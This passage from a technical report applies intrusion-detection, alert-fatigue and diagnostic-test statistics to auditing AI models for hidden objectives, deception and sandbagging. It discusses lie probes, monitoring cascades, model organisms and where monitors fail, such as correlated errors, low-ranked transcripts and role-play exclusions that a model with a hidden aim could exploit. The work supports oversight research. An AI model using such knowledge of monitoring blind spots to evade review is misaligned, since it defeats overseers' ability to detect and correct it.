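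The best rule for combining detectors can be very different from counting flags. In one illustration, two hypothetical detectors have a likelihood ratio of 5 when both flag an event, 2 when neither does, and only 0.4 or 0.33 when just one does. An event that neither detector flags is therefore more suspicious than an event flagged by only one. This can happen when the detectors' errors are correlated, and an auditor who assumed independence would miss it.

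The result supports ranking combinations by measured likelihood ratios, but Gu and colleagues could measure those ratios because they had injected the attacks themselves. They also had far more events than an auditor has models.

### Do different detectors miss the same attacks?

Antivirus engines offer a large test of whether separately built detectors miss the same threats. In *Diversity for Security*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) ran 32 engines on 1,599 malicious programs that decoy computers had collected in 2008. Because vendors keep adding signatures, the researchers resubmitted each program daily for up to 30 days. They dropped the six worst engines so that weak products would not exaggerate the benefit of combining several.

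The table shows how many combinations of the remaining 26 engines caught every program on every day, counting a program as caught if any engine in the combination raised an alert.

| Engines combined | Possible combinations | Combinations that missed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 0% |
| 2 | 325 | 25% |
| 3 | 2,600 | 52% |
| 5 | 65,780 | 87% |
| 10 | 5,311,735 | 99.9% |
| 15 | 7,726,160 | 100% |

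A second engine often detected what the first missed. The worst pair missed less than 1% of submissions, while the worst of the 26 single engines missed more than 1%. Engines also differed in how quickly they began detecting a new program, so a combination left a computer exposed only until the fastest vendor reacted. Some engines also stopped detecting programs they had caught earlier.

The misses were still far from independent. *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2012), a fuller analysis of the same data, found that the ten best engines missed almost nothing on at least three-quarters of the programs, but they missed the hardest program at least half the time.

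None of those ten engines missed more than 0.32% of all submissions. If their misses had been independent, five of them would have missed the same submission less than once in ten billion submissions. The engines' failures followed the pattern that Eckhardt and Lee described for software, in which a few inputs are hard for almost every program.

The study could not measure false alarms because it included no harmless files. An engine that flagged every file would have had a perfect score. AuditBench has the same limitation. The antivirus engines were also not fully independent. The service that ran them shares submitted programs with all the vendors, so some later detections may have resulted from the researchers' own submissions.

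Detectors can also look more different than they are. *Dynamical Analysis of Diversity in Rule-Based Open Source Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Asad and Gashi, 2022) compared Snort with Suricata, another signature-based system, and found very little overlap between their alerts. Asad and colleagues later explained that this was misleading because the comparison had matched alerts by address, port and time, and the two systems may record different ports or times for the same attack. Many alerts that seemed to come from only one system may therefore have had an unrecognised counterpart in the other.

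Asad and colleagues used traffic with known attacks to test about 70 sets of rules that Snort and Suricata used between 2017 and 2020. On traffic from 2017, Snort's true-positive rate fell by more than 5% with the 2018 rules, then rose by more than 19% with the 2020 rules. The share of harmless traffic that Snort passed also fell by 1.6% with the 2020 rules. Because the dataset had 456,752 harmless connections and only 2,216 malicious ones, the update gained at most a few hundred detections and added about 7,000 false alarms.

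An update can therefore change a sensor's error rates substantially, even though the sensor keeps the same name and purpose. Weights fitted to the 2019 rules would have been wrong a year later. The same could happen when a developer applies a probe or a self-report adapter to a new version of a model.

### What carries over to an AI audit

Auditors can remove duplicates in almost the same way. Suppose a probe flags ten transcripts that all end with the same oddly worded question. If each flag has a likelihood ratio of 12, multiplying the ratios gives about 62 billion. But if the wording alone triggered the probe, the ten flags are one piece of evidence and the correct ratio is closer to 12. Audit records could also use a common format, with fields for the prompt, model version, setting, method and judge. Flags that match on most of these fields would be candidates for merging.

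Deciding whether two findings describe the same behaviour is harder. A self-report might describe "excessive agreement" where an oracle reports "a wish to please", and neither has an address or port to compare. If a judge matches findings too strictly, the methods will look independent, as happened with Snort and Suricata, and if it matches them too loosely, they will appear to agree when they don't. The auditor can check the judge on pairs of reports about model organisms, where the right matches are known.

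Root causes also have clear counterparts in AI auditing. Llama's tendency to confess to behaviours it does not have can produce false alarms in several methods, just as permitted uploads did in several of a network's reports. The auditor may be able to find the cause by checking what the flagged transcripts have in common, which is how AuditBench found the error in its training data. Auditors can also reword the suspect question and run the same model again, whereas network operators cannot replay an attacker's decisions. If the flags disappear, the wording was probably the cause, or at least a necessary part of it.

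Linking evidence by prerequisites and consequences is less reliable in an audit than on a network, where an analyst can check whether the mail server runs the vulnerable program. The links in an audit are usually interpretations. For example, a desire to please graders could explain both why a model puts chocolate in the wrong recipe and why it is interested in graders, but a skilled writer could connect many other pairs of oddities. A link is more convincing if it leads to a new prediction that comes true, such as that the model will exploit another grader error once it learns of one.

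The comparison with AI auditing is weakest on how separate the sources of evidence are. Sensors in different parts of a network receive different traffic, so one may record a scan at the web server while another records a break-in at the payroll server. Auditing methods examine the same model, and often the same transcript. They are more like two sensors on the same cable, whose alerts Valdes and Skinner's software would merge into a single incident.

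An auditor can partly recreate the separation by giving each method its own prompts and settings, so that one bad question doesn't affect every result. This would not help if the model doesn't recognise its own goal.

Network researchers also have more cases with known answers than AI auditors do. They can inject attacks into real traffic or collect malicious programs with decoys, and harmless traffic is plentiful. Asad and colleagues could estimate a false-positive rate from hundreds of thousands of connections, while an auditor may have a few dozen clean models at most. Once someone has identified a malicious program, vendors can share a signature that protects every customer from copies of it. But a hidden objective may exist in only one model, so finding it may not help auditors recognise other hidden objectives.

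This advantage is smaller than it looks because confirmed successful break-ins at any one site are rare. Tests with injected attacks, like tests with model organisms, measure only how well a detector finds what somebody chose to plant.

### Why learned detectors disappointed

Signatures remained in wide use partly because detectors that learn from data fell short of expectations. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson examined why in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They noted that few sites used the many machine-learning detectors researchers had published for unusual traffic, even though machine learning had succeeded in areas such as product recommendations and spam filtering.

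Sommer and Paxson argued that machine learning is better at finding things similar to its training examples than at finding something new. A spam filter can learn from many examples of both spam and ordinary messages. An anomaly detector learns mainly from normal traffic, so it has to treat everything unfamiliar as a possible attack, which works only if the training data cover nearly all normal activity.

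Lie probes avoid part of this problem because they are trained on examples of both lies and honest answers. But the lies in an audit may not resemble the training examples, a problem that EleutherAI and Hopkins and colleagues both ran into. Intrusion detection and AI auditing both lack examples of the cases that matter most.

Normal network traffic varies so much that unusual activity is common and mostly harmless. A new application or a burst of downloads can look as strange as an attack. AI audits have a similar problem, because language models write fiction, play characters and argue for positions on request, and this harmless text can resemble deception.

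Errors also do more harm in intrusion detection than in product recommendation. A shopping site loses little by recommending the wrong book, but an analyst has to investigate each false alarm, and one missed attack can do serious damage. A detector that is accurate enough for recommendations may therefore be useless for security. Audits also need high accuracy, because an error could delay the release of a sound model or allow the release of a dangerous one.

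Even when an anomaly score is correct, the analyst still has to find out what happened. Sommer and Paxson called this a semantic gap. A signature alert usually identifies the attack, whereas an anomaly alert may show only that some traffic was unusual. Lie probes have the same gap, and activation readouts and self-reports can only partly fill it.

Evaluation was also difficult. Sites rarely publish real traffic because it contains private information, so researchers relied heavily on a few old, artificial datasets. Even well-established tools remain difficult to compare. *Multi Dimensional Quality Evaluation of Open Source IDS IPS Tools* (Thakurathi and Ansari, 2026) reports that no independent framework existed for comparing Zeek, Snort 3 and Suricata, the three most widely deployed open-source systems, on several aspects of quality at once. Earlier comparisons had covered only one aspect,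 left out one of the tools, or used outdated data.

Sommer and Paxson recommended that security teams using machine learning give each detector a narrow task, decide in advance which attacks it should find, and examine why it succeeds or fails instead of relying on its overall score. An auditor could follow this advice by building a probe for one kind of behaviour, such as sandbagging, and checking which features of the transcripts determine its scores. Several such probes would still leave gaps wherever a model hides something nobody thought to look for.

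## How many false alarms can reviewers handle?

People still have to read the alerts that remain after software has merged and grouped them. The number left depends mostly on how often the detector flags clean cases, because clean cases vastly outnumber bad ones. A detector can catch nearly every bad case and still be useless if reviewers can't find the few true alerts among thousands of false ones.

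### Axelsson's base-rate argument

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small computer network that writes a million log records a day. There are two attempted intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in about ten records, so about 20 records in a million contain traces of an intrusion. At that base rate, Bayes' rule gives the following results.

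| True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 67% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

Missing 30% of intrusions is a problem, but it barely changes how far an analyst can trust an alert. A higher false-positive rate greatly reduces that trust, which is why Axelsson called the false-alarm rate the limiting factor. The absence of an alert is nearly always correct, but only because intrusions are so rare, and the same would be true of a detector that never raised an alert.

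Axelsson also assumed that the network's one security officer could not cope if more than about half of the alarms were false. Nobody had tested this in computer security, so Axelsson relied on research from places such as power stations, paper mills and large ships. That research suggested that most operators would have lost faith in an alarm system by that point.

### A million transcripts a day

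The same arithmetic applies to an AI developer that monitors a model in use. Suppose the model produces a million transcripts a day and ten of them show a hidden behaviour. A test that catches 90% of bad transcripts and flags 1% of clean ones would be better than most of the lie probes described earlier. It would raise 9 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones. If reviewers spent five minutes on each alert, they would need more than 830 hours a day, or the work of over 100 people.

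The developer could run a second test on the flagged transcripts. Suppose it catches 80% of bad transcripts and flags 1% of clean ones.

| Tests | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Reading time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test only | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% | 834 hours |
| Both, with independent errors | 7 | 100 | 7% | 9 hours |
| Both, if the second repeats a fifth of the first's errors | 7 | 2,000 | 0.4% | 167 hours |

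One reviewer could nearly handle the second row, while the third would need about 21 reviewers. Yet the overlap in the third row corresponds to a within-class correlation of only 0.19 among clean transcripts, about half the average Kohli found among nine judge models.

The number of false alarms depends on how often the second test flags clean transcripts that the first test has already flagged. In the third row, it flags 20% of these transcripts, although it flags only 1% of clean transcripts in general.

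The developer can easily estimate this rate without labels. More than 99.9% of the first test's alerts are false, so the share of those alerts that the second test also flags is almost exactly this rate. A share close to 1% means the errors are close to independent, while a share of 20% means the second test is removing far fewer false alarms than expected.

### Wrong alerts and harmless ones

Many companies have a security operations centre, a team that watches their networks and investigates alerts. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in these centres and interviewed 21, from seven centres. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and 12 agreed that most intrusion detection systems produce an overwhelming number of alerts. Nearly half received fewer than 5,000 alerts a day, but some in teams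 of fewer than 20 analysts received over 100,000.

The share of real threats also varied. One respondent found that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was real, and another found that 1 in 4 was. The paper's title comes from an interviewee who put the share of false positives at 99%.

The researchers asked analysts what they meant by a false positive and found that most were "benign triggers", where the rule works as intended but the activity is legitimate. For example, a rule that looks for vulnerable versions of Java constantly raises alerts at companies that knowingly run old software. A false alarm in the strict sense has no security event behind it. For example, one customer sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table", which is also the name of a database command for deleting data, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack.

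This distinction may help explain why studies disagree about how serious the problem is. Alahmadi and colleagues cite an earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues, in which analysts did not consider false positives a significant issue. Analysts who see a benign trigger as a sign that the tool is working correctly might say this even if such alerts take up much of their day.

AI monitoring produces both wrong alerts, such as when a lie probe flags an honest answer, and correct alerts about harmless behavior, such as when it flags a lie the model told because the user asked it to play a swindler. A better probe would fix the wrong alerts. Filtering out the harmless lies takes more context, such as the user's instructions, and retraining the probe to ignore them could make it worse at finding the lies that matter. A false-positive rate measured only on honest answers also leaves out the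 harmless lies, so the share of useless alerts in practice may be much higher than reviewers would expect from the test.

An exclusion, such as a rule to ignore role-play, quickly reduces false alarms, but it creates a permanent blind spot if nobody later removes the rule. A model with a hidden aim could then pursue that aim unnoticed whenever a conversation looked like fiction. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that such exclusions accumulate and persist in collections of security rules.

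### Do reviewers miss more when most alerts are false?

In 2013, attackers stole customers' credit card data from the American retailer Target. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that a new $1.6 million detection tool found the attackers' software and raised an alarm. Target's security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to the team in Minneapolis, which took no action. The tool could have deleted the software automatically, but staff had turned that function off. The researchers say most security centres avoid automatic responses because they don't trust the alarms.

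The story fits the idea of alert fatigue, but we can't tell from one ignored alarm why it was ignored. Layman and Roden (2023) tested the effect directly in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*. They asked 52 volunteers at a university to judge 50 simulated alarms about users who had logged in from two distant cities within a short time. Of the 50 alarms, 25 were false for one group and 43 for the other.

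| Median result | 50% of alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| Share of true alarms escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Share of escalated alarms that were true | 80% | 33% |
| Time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The difference in the first row is not statistically significant, so the experiment did not show that people miss more attacks when 86% of alarms are false. But the test was weak, because each person in the second group had only seven true alarms. That group's average detection rate was lower, at 69% against 78%.

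The mix of alarms alone can account for the large fall in the second row. Based on the group averages, people in the first group escalated about 20% of false alarms. If the second group had judged alarms the same way, about 39% of their escalations would have been true alarms. Their actual average was 42%. Both groups judged about three-quarters of the alarms correctly. The clearer sign of a change in behaviour is that the second group spent longer on each alarm, averaging 21 seconds instead of 16.

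Every session lasted less than an hour, so the experiment couldn't measure fatigue that builds up over months. The highest share of false alerts it tested was also well below that in the transcript example, where more than 90% of alerts are false even in the best case.

Detection does seem to suffer when real attacks are very rare. Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave participants 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. The attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Layman and Roden suggest the two studies' results may differ because of how rare true cases were.

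Practice with more true cases may help reviewers. Layman and Roden describe an experiment by Dutt and colleagues (2012) in which some participants trained on a set of alarms with 52% real threats and others on a set with 12%. Both groups then judged a set with 32% real threats. The group that trained on more real threats found more of the threats in this set and raised fewer false alarms.

An AI developer could use this result by planting transcripts from model organisms in the reviewers' queue. Reviewers would then see bad cases more often, and the developer could measure how alert they still were by the share of planted transcripts they missed. The extra transcripts would take some time to read, and the developer could overestimate the reviewers' alertness if planted transcripts were easier to recognise than real bad cases.

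Reviewers may also be right without being able to explain why. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alarms from their own workplace. The employees judged 83% of the alarms correctly but rarely gave a correct justification. This matters for an audit because the next person to look at a transcript needs to know what the first reviewer found suspicious.

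### Cascades

A cascade runs a test that uses few resources on everything and a more demanding test only where it is needed. Two AI developers published measurements of such systems in January 2026. Both systems look for users who misuse a model rather than for hidden behaviour in the model, but both tasks involve finding rare cases in large volumes.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe is the first stage of a cascade, which passes a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and flags it if the score is above an upper one. A language model decides the cases in between. The table compares the error rates of the probe that the researchers selected with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, used alone as the judge.

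| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Flags ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flags ordinary very long prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Flags harmless questions about security | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Misses short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses attacks spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Misses attacks using known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Misses attacks disguised by another model | 42.5% | 20.7% |

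Kramár and colleagues combined all errors into one weighted score, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. A cascade, in which a probe checks every prompt and passes some to Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored better than Gemini alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. When the probe passed on 8% of prompts, the error was lower than for the probe or Gemini alone, but it rose again when the probe passed on many more.

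The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the gain in accuracy is uncertain, but running a probe takes less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to run a language model.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for protecting against attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers started with a single classifier that read every exchange. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, which was about a third of the size, used about a third of the compute, and passed on roughly 10% of traffic. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the two together use 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. Replacing the first stage with a linear probe therefore saved a lot of compute. The final system uses a probe first, then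 combines a probe with a separate classifier, and needs less than a fortieth of the compute of the single classifier.

The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial where its decisions did not affect users. An earlier generation had refused 0.38%. Hired attackers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break the system and found no technique that got detailed answers to all eight test questions.

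A false-alarm rate of 0.05% is excellent compared with the detectors described so far, but it would still produce about 500 false flags in a million transcripts. If only ten transcripts were bad, at most 2% of the flags would be real. Anthropic's system is usable at that rate because it blocks exchanges automatically, so a false alarm means a user is refused one answer and no reviewer is needed. A developer looking for hidden behaviour usually needs a person to decide what each flagged transcript means.

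The main drawback of a cascade is that a bad case the first stage passes never reaches the second. Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this by setting the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. In tests of the two-classifier version, attackers found five serious weaknesses in 569,000 attempts, about the same rate as the two in 226,000 for the single classifier. With so few weaknesses found, the true rates could still differ considerably.

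Known attacks gave Anthropic a way to choose that threshold. A developer looking for hidden behaviour would have to choose it using model organisms.

### Ranking under a fixed budget

A developer can also give its reviewers only as many transcripts as they can read, choosing those with the highest scores. But the reviewers may then see only a very small share of the bad transcripts.

Suppose the scores of bad and clean transcripts follow bell curves with the same spread. The table shows the share of bad transcripts that would rank high enough for a reviewer to read.

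| AUROC of the score | 100 reviews per million | 1,000 reviews per million | 10,000 reviews per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 4% | 14% | 37% |
| 0.983 | 24% | 46% | 75% |
| 0.998 | 61% | 82% | 95% |

An AUROC of 0.92 is close to the best median results for lie detectors on model organisms. With 100 reviews a day, a detector at that level would still bring only 4% of bad transcripts to a reviewer. AUROC measures the whole ranking, but reviewers would see only the top 0.01% of it. Raising the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.983 would help more here than increasing the number of reviews tenfold.

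Low figures matter less if the aim is to discover that a model has a hidden behaviour, since one clear example may be enough to start an investigation. If there are ten bad transcripts a day and reviewers have a 4.3% chance of reading each, they have about a 95% chance of reading at least one within a week. This assumes that the transcripts' scores are independent. If the behaviour always takes a form that the detector scores low, reviewers could go months without reading an example.

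### Grouping and triage by language models

Grouping similar alerts, as network operators do, should work best on false alerts that two tests share. If both tests raise the same 2,000 false alerts, many of them probably have the same few causes, such as a style of fiction or an ambiguous question. A reviewer could read several examples from each group instead of all 2,000. But the reviewer could miss a true alert by dismissing the group it is in.

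Language models can do more of the reading. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, March 2026) describes a system that reviews the work of OpenAI's coding agents after each session. A model called GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the agents' actions and written reasoning, then sends suspicious cases to people.

OpenAI also reported that in about five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of agent sessions and raised roughly 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests by staff. That is about seven moderate alerts a day, and at most 1 session in 10,000. The monitor raised no alerts at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for cases such as coherent scheming.

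A small team can easily read seven alerts a day, so the volume need not cause fatigue at this scale. But the figures don't include how many bad sessions the monitor missed. A model that triages strictly produces a short queue both when the other sessions are clean and when it fails to recognise problems in them.

By October, OpenAI had a longer cascade. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model that reviews their findings, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. The automated stages after the probes all rely on language models, so they are likely to share some errors.

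Models can also search for problems that nobody has defined. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had reasoning models examine users' responses to detect when an AI system had done something wrong and work out what it was. A user's complaint doesn't depend on the monitored model's activations or honesty. It is less useful for detecting behaviour that users don't notice, and hidden behaviour is often meant to escape their notice.

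Close investigation by language models can be expensive. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, investigated a hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million fragments of files. METR used AI to analyse them and spent roughly $400,000, or about $300 per transcript if the fragments are ignored. Even at that expense, the investigators had doubts about whether they could trust the AI's analysis of the agents. Nobody could investigate 10,000 alerts a day in that much depth.

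### Many weak leads about one model

A pre-release audit covers one model instead of a stream of transcripts, so the base rate is much higher. In the transcript example, 1 in 100,000 was bad. If 1 model in 100 has a hidden behaviour, and a test catches 90% of bad models and flags 1% of clean ones, a flagged model has a 48% chance of being bad. With the same error rates, a flagged transcript had less than a 0.1% chance of being bad.

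In an audit, fatigue is more likely to come from a long list of weak leads about the same model. The list might include five possible behaviours from a self-report, an odd finding from an oracle, and a partial confession in a prefilled answer. Each lead takes time to check, and an auditor may examine the last less carefully than the first. Investigator agents have a similar problem when noisy tools use up their limited budget.

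Suppose an audit of a bad model produces 40 leads and one of them is real. A follow-up test confirms 80% of real leads and 10% of false ones, so on average it leaves 0.8 real leads and 3.9 false ones. A second follow-up with the same rates and independent errors leaves 0.64 real leads and 0.39 false ones. A surviving lead is only then more likely to be real than false. If the second test instead repeated half of the first one's false confirmations, about two false leads would survive.

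Two rounds of testing still don't reliably clear a sound model. If a sound model also produced 40 leads, at least one would survive both tests 33% of the time. The auditor should therefore record how many leads were checked, including those that failed a test, because one surviving lead out of 40 is much weaker evidence than one out of three.

Ranking the leads by likely harm and plausibility helps the auditor spend the most time on the ones that matter most. Because the auditor can run the model on new prompts, they can test any lead, even one that began with a single strange sentence, as thoroughly as the time before release allows.

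## How can weights and thresholds be set without confirmed cases?

To set weights and thresholds, an auditor needs models known to be clean and models known to be bad. Clean models are fairly easy to find, but the only confirmed bad ones are model organisms. Weights fitted to model organisms will work for a real case only if the organisms resemble it, and some may not have the belief or aim that researchers attribute to them.

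### Doubtful labels

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. In a comparison they borrow from the study of animals, a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden, may have whined only because whining has worked before. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably more like the dog, so a detector that works on it might not work on a model that deceives strategically.

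Changing the circumstances can help separate the two explanations. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, habit is the better explanation. Smith and colleagues suggest similar tests for models, but they expect fine-tuned model organisms to raise much the same questions about belief and motive as ordinary models.

Cooney and colleagues looked at what evidence of belief the developers of seven families of organisms had offered.

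| Organisms | Evidence that the model has the hidden belief |
|---|---|
| Password-locked models, an earlier set of sandbagging models, AuditBench | None; the developers checked only the behaviour |
| Models with a secret word, an encoded instruction or a family of trigger phrases | The tests used material absent from training, but a learned reflex could still explain the results |
| Models that assume the user's gender | Answers to new questions usually fit the assumed gender |

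Even the last group is uncertain. Cooney and colleagues gave these models tasks that depend on gender without mentioning it, such as translating a sentence into French. An earlier organism trained to assume a female user assumed a male user 23% of the time. Their own organisms assumed the intended gender in 60% of cases when built on one base model and 78% when built on the other. A perfectly consistent model would still score below 100%, because some answers don't require a choice of gender.

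Labels can also be wrong for a simpler reason, such as errors in the answer key. In one public dataset, a model counts as lying if it answers a hazardous question correctly in a neutral setting and wrongly under pressure. Cooney and colleagues checked the answer key with another model, whose results conflicted with 13% of the labels on honest samples and 34% of those on lies.

Mislabelled cases distort the weights. Suppose a probe flags 80% of real lies and 5% of sincere answers. If half of the organisms' supposed lies are sincere, the probe will flag only 42.5% of them, and the auditor will assign a flag a likelihood ratio of 8.5 instead of 16. Removing doubtful cases can cause the opposite error. For example, weights fitted to the lies that passed Cooney and colleagues' filter would favour any method that reads the written reasoning.

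### A threshold error and its effect

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a lie probe that caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of ordinary replies. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code.

The probe scores a reply by averaging its token scores, so the threshold should be the average that only 1% of ordinary replies exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens of all replies and used the score that 1% of individual tokens exceed. With the correct threshold, the true-positive rate on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. The original threshold must therefore have been too low and would have flagged more than 1% of ordinary replies.

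An auditor who relied on the published rates would have assigned a flag a likelihood ratio of 96 instead of 73, a small difference. They would have assigned a pass (no flag) a ratio of 0.04 instead of 0.27, and so would have treated it as strong evidence of honesty when it was fairly weak.

Results can be very sensitive to the threshold even when the code is right. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for false statements by AI agents and found an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of bad transcripts when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%.

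An auditor with few clean cases can't choose between those two thresholds reliably. If the auditor has 100 clean cases and sets the threshold at their highest score, the actual false-positive rate will average about 1%, but it has a 13% chance of exceeding 2% and a 39% chance of being below 0.5%.

### What a small sample can establish

If a method's false-positive rate is f, the chance that it raises no alarm on n independent clean cases is (1 − f)ⁿ. For f = 1%, this falls to 5% at n = 299. An auditor therefore needs about 300 clean cases without an alarm to show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. The requirement rises to 473 cases with one false alarm and 628 with two.

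A developer could make 300 clean models by fine-tuning copies of one base model on harmless data, but the copies would share the base model's quirks, such as Llama's tendency to confess. The developer could use 300 real models instead, but if 1% of models have a hidden behaviour, about three of the 300 would not be clean.

Bad models are scarcer than clean ones. Suppose a method flags 8 of 13 model organisms and 1 of 20 clean models. Its true-positive rate is 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 32% to 86%. A flag has a likelihood ratio of about 12, with an interval from about 1.7 to 87. At a base rate of 1%, the probability that a flagged model is bad could therefore be anywhere from 2% to 47%.

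Correlations are even harder to measure. If two methods' scores have a correlation of 0.5 across 13 organisms, the 95% interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.82. Four methods are worth 1.2 independent ones if each pair's correlation is at the upper end of that interval, and at least four if it is at the lower end. The auditor would need about 220 organisms to narrow the interval to roughly 0.4–0.6.

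These calculations also assume that the organisms are independent. The 13 organisms in Cooney and colleagues' study cover only seven behaviours and are built on two closely related versions of Qwen. With seven independent cases, the interval for the same correlation would run from −0.41 to 0.91.

### Why transcripts are not independent cases

A researcher can generate thousands of transcripts from one organism, but they all come from the same training run and concern the same behaviour. The formula for the effective number of signals therefore applies here too. If each organism supplies m transcripts, and results from the same organism have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is the total number of transcripts divided by 1 + ρ(m − 1). Survey statisticians call this divisor the design effect.

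Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probe on 2,442 lies from eight organisms, or about 305 each. Its catch rates ranged from 5% to 94% across organisms, which implies a ρ of about 0.3. The design effect is then about 92, so the 2,442 lies carry about as much information as 26 independent ones. If the lies were independent, the 95% interval for the average catch rate would run from 38% to 42%. An interval calculated from the eight organisms' rates runs from 17% to 62%. The wider interval is the relevant one for an auditor who wants to know how the probe would do on a ninth organism.

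The same problem affects ordinary benchmarks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for clusters of related questions can more than triple standard errors, and recommends reporting the number of clusters. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, the usual corrections need about 50 clusters. With 11 to 20 models, a significance test meant to have a 5% false positive rate has a rate of 8–12%.

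Treating repeated judgements as independent can also change a study's conclusion. Hossain and colleagues compared two sets of answers using 1,000 votes, one from each of ten judges on each of 100 pairs. A test that counted every vote separately gave a z-score of 2.03, just above the usual threshold for significance. Counting each pair once gave 1.52, which is not significant. For one type of question, the first test was significant and the second was not in 28% of resampled panels.

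### Holding out whole families

Fitted weights need testing on model organisms that the auditor did not use to fit them, and a random split is not enough. AuditBench has four models with each of its 14 behaviours. If an auditor randomly holds out 11 of the 56 models, each held-out model has a 99.5% chance of sharing its behaviour with at least one model in the training set. The test would then mostly measure how well the rule detects behaviours it was fitted on.

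The auditor should hold out all versions of one behaviour, fit the weights on the rest, and repeat this for each behaviour. Holding out whole training methods and base models also makes sense, because how well many tools worked depended heavily on how the target was trained. Researchers have reused several AuditBench behaviours, so related organisms in other studies count as versions of the same behaviour.

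This usually produces lower scores. The fine-tuned Gemma detector, for example, did much worse on unfamiliar types of lie. Only the lower scores are relevant to an audit for an unknown behaviour, and even they may be too high, because researchers had to think of every held-out family in order to build it.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Medicine has a similar problem when no test for a disease is perfect. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) shows how to estimate the accuracy of two tests without knowing who is ill. The method requires two populations with different rates of the disease.

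Everyone takes both tests, so the results in each population fall into four groups: both positive, only the first positive, only the second positive, and both negative. The four shares add up to 1, so knowing three of them gives the fourth. Two populations therefore provide six observable quantities. There are also six unknowns: each test's false-positive and false-negative rates, and the disease's frequency in each population. Hui and Walter could therefore solve for all six.

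The method was applied to two skin tests for tuberculosis, using data on 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. It estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that one test missed 3.4% of cases and the other 3.1%. These miss rates were close to the 3.0% and 3.3% that the study supplying the sanatorium data had found among 362 patients with confirmed tuberculosis.

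The calculation works only if each test has the same error rates in both populations, the two tests' errors are independent, and the disease is more common in one population. The equations also have a second solution in which ill and healthy people swap places, so the researcher has to assume that the tests are better than guessing.

An auditor could use two groups of models with different base rates, such as models trained in environments with and without known loopholes. Using model organisms as the second group would guarantee different base rates. But a method may catch a larger share of model organisms than of real cases, which would violate the assumption of equal error rates.

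With three or more methods, one population can be enough. R yes/no methods applied to S populations give (2ᴿ − 1)S observable quantities and 2R + S unknowns. In one population, two methods give three quantities for five unknowns, which is too few. Three methods give seven of each, and four give 15 quantities for nine unknowns.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a procedure for several observers who may disagree about a patient. For an audit, it would work as follows:

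1. Guess which models are bad, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each method's error rates as though the guesses were right.
3. Use those rates and Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability that each model is bad.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

### How shared errors mislead these methods

These procedures estimate each method's accuracy from its agreement with the others. If two methods agree because they make the same mistakes, the procedures still count that agreement as evidence that both are accurate.

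Suppose two methods each catch 60% of bad models and flag 5% of clean ones, with a correlation of 0.3 within each class. Let A be the share of bad models that both methods flag, and B the share of clean models that both flag. The correlation makes A 43.2% and B 1.7%. When two methods have the same true-positive rate t and false-positive rate f, Hui and Walter's estimates of these rates are the two solutions of

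x² = B + (A − B)(x − f) / (t − f)

The solutions are 73% and 2.9%, so both methods look better than they are.

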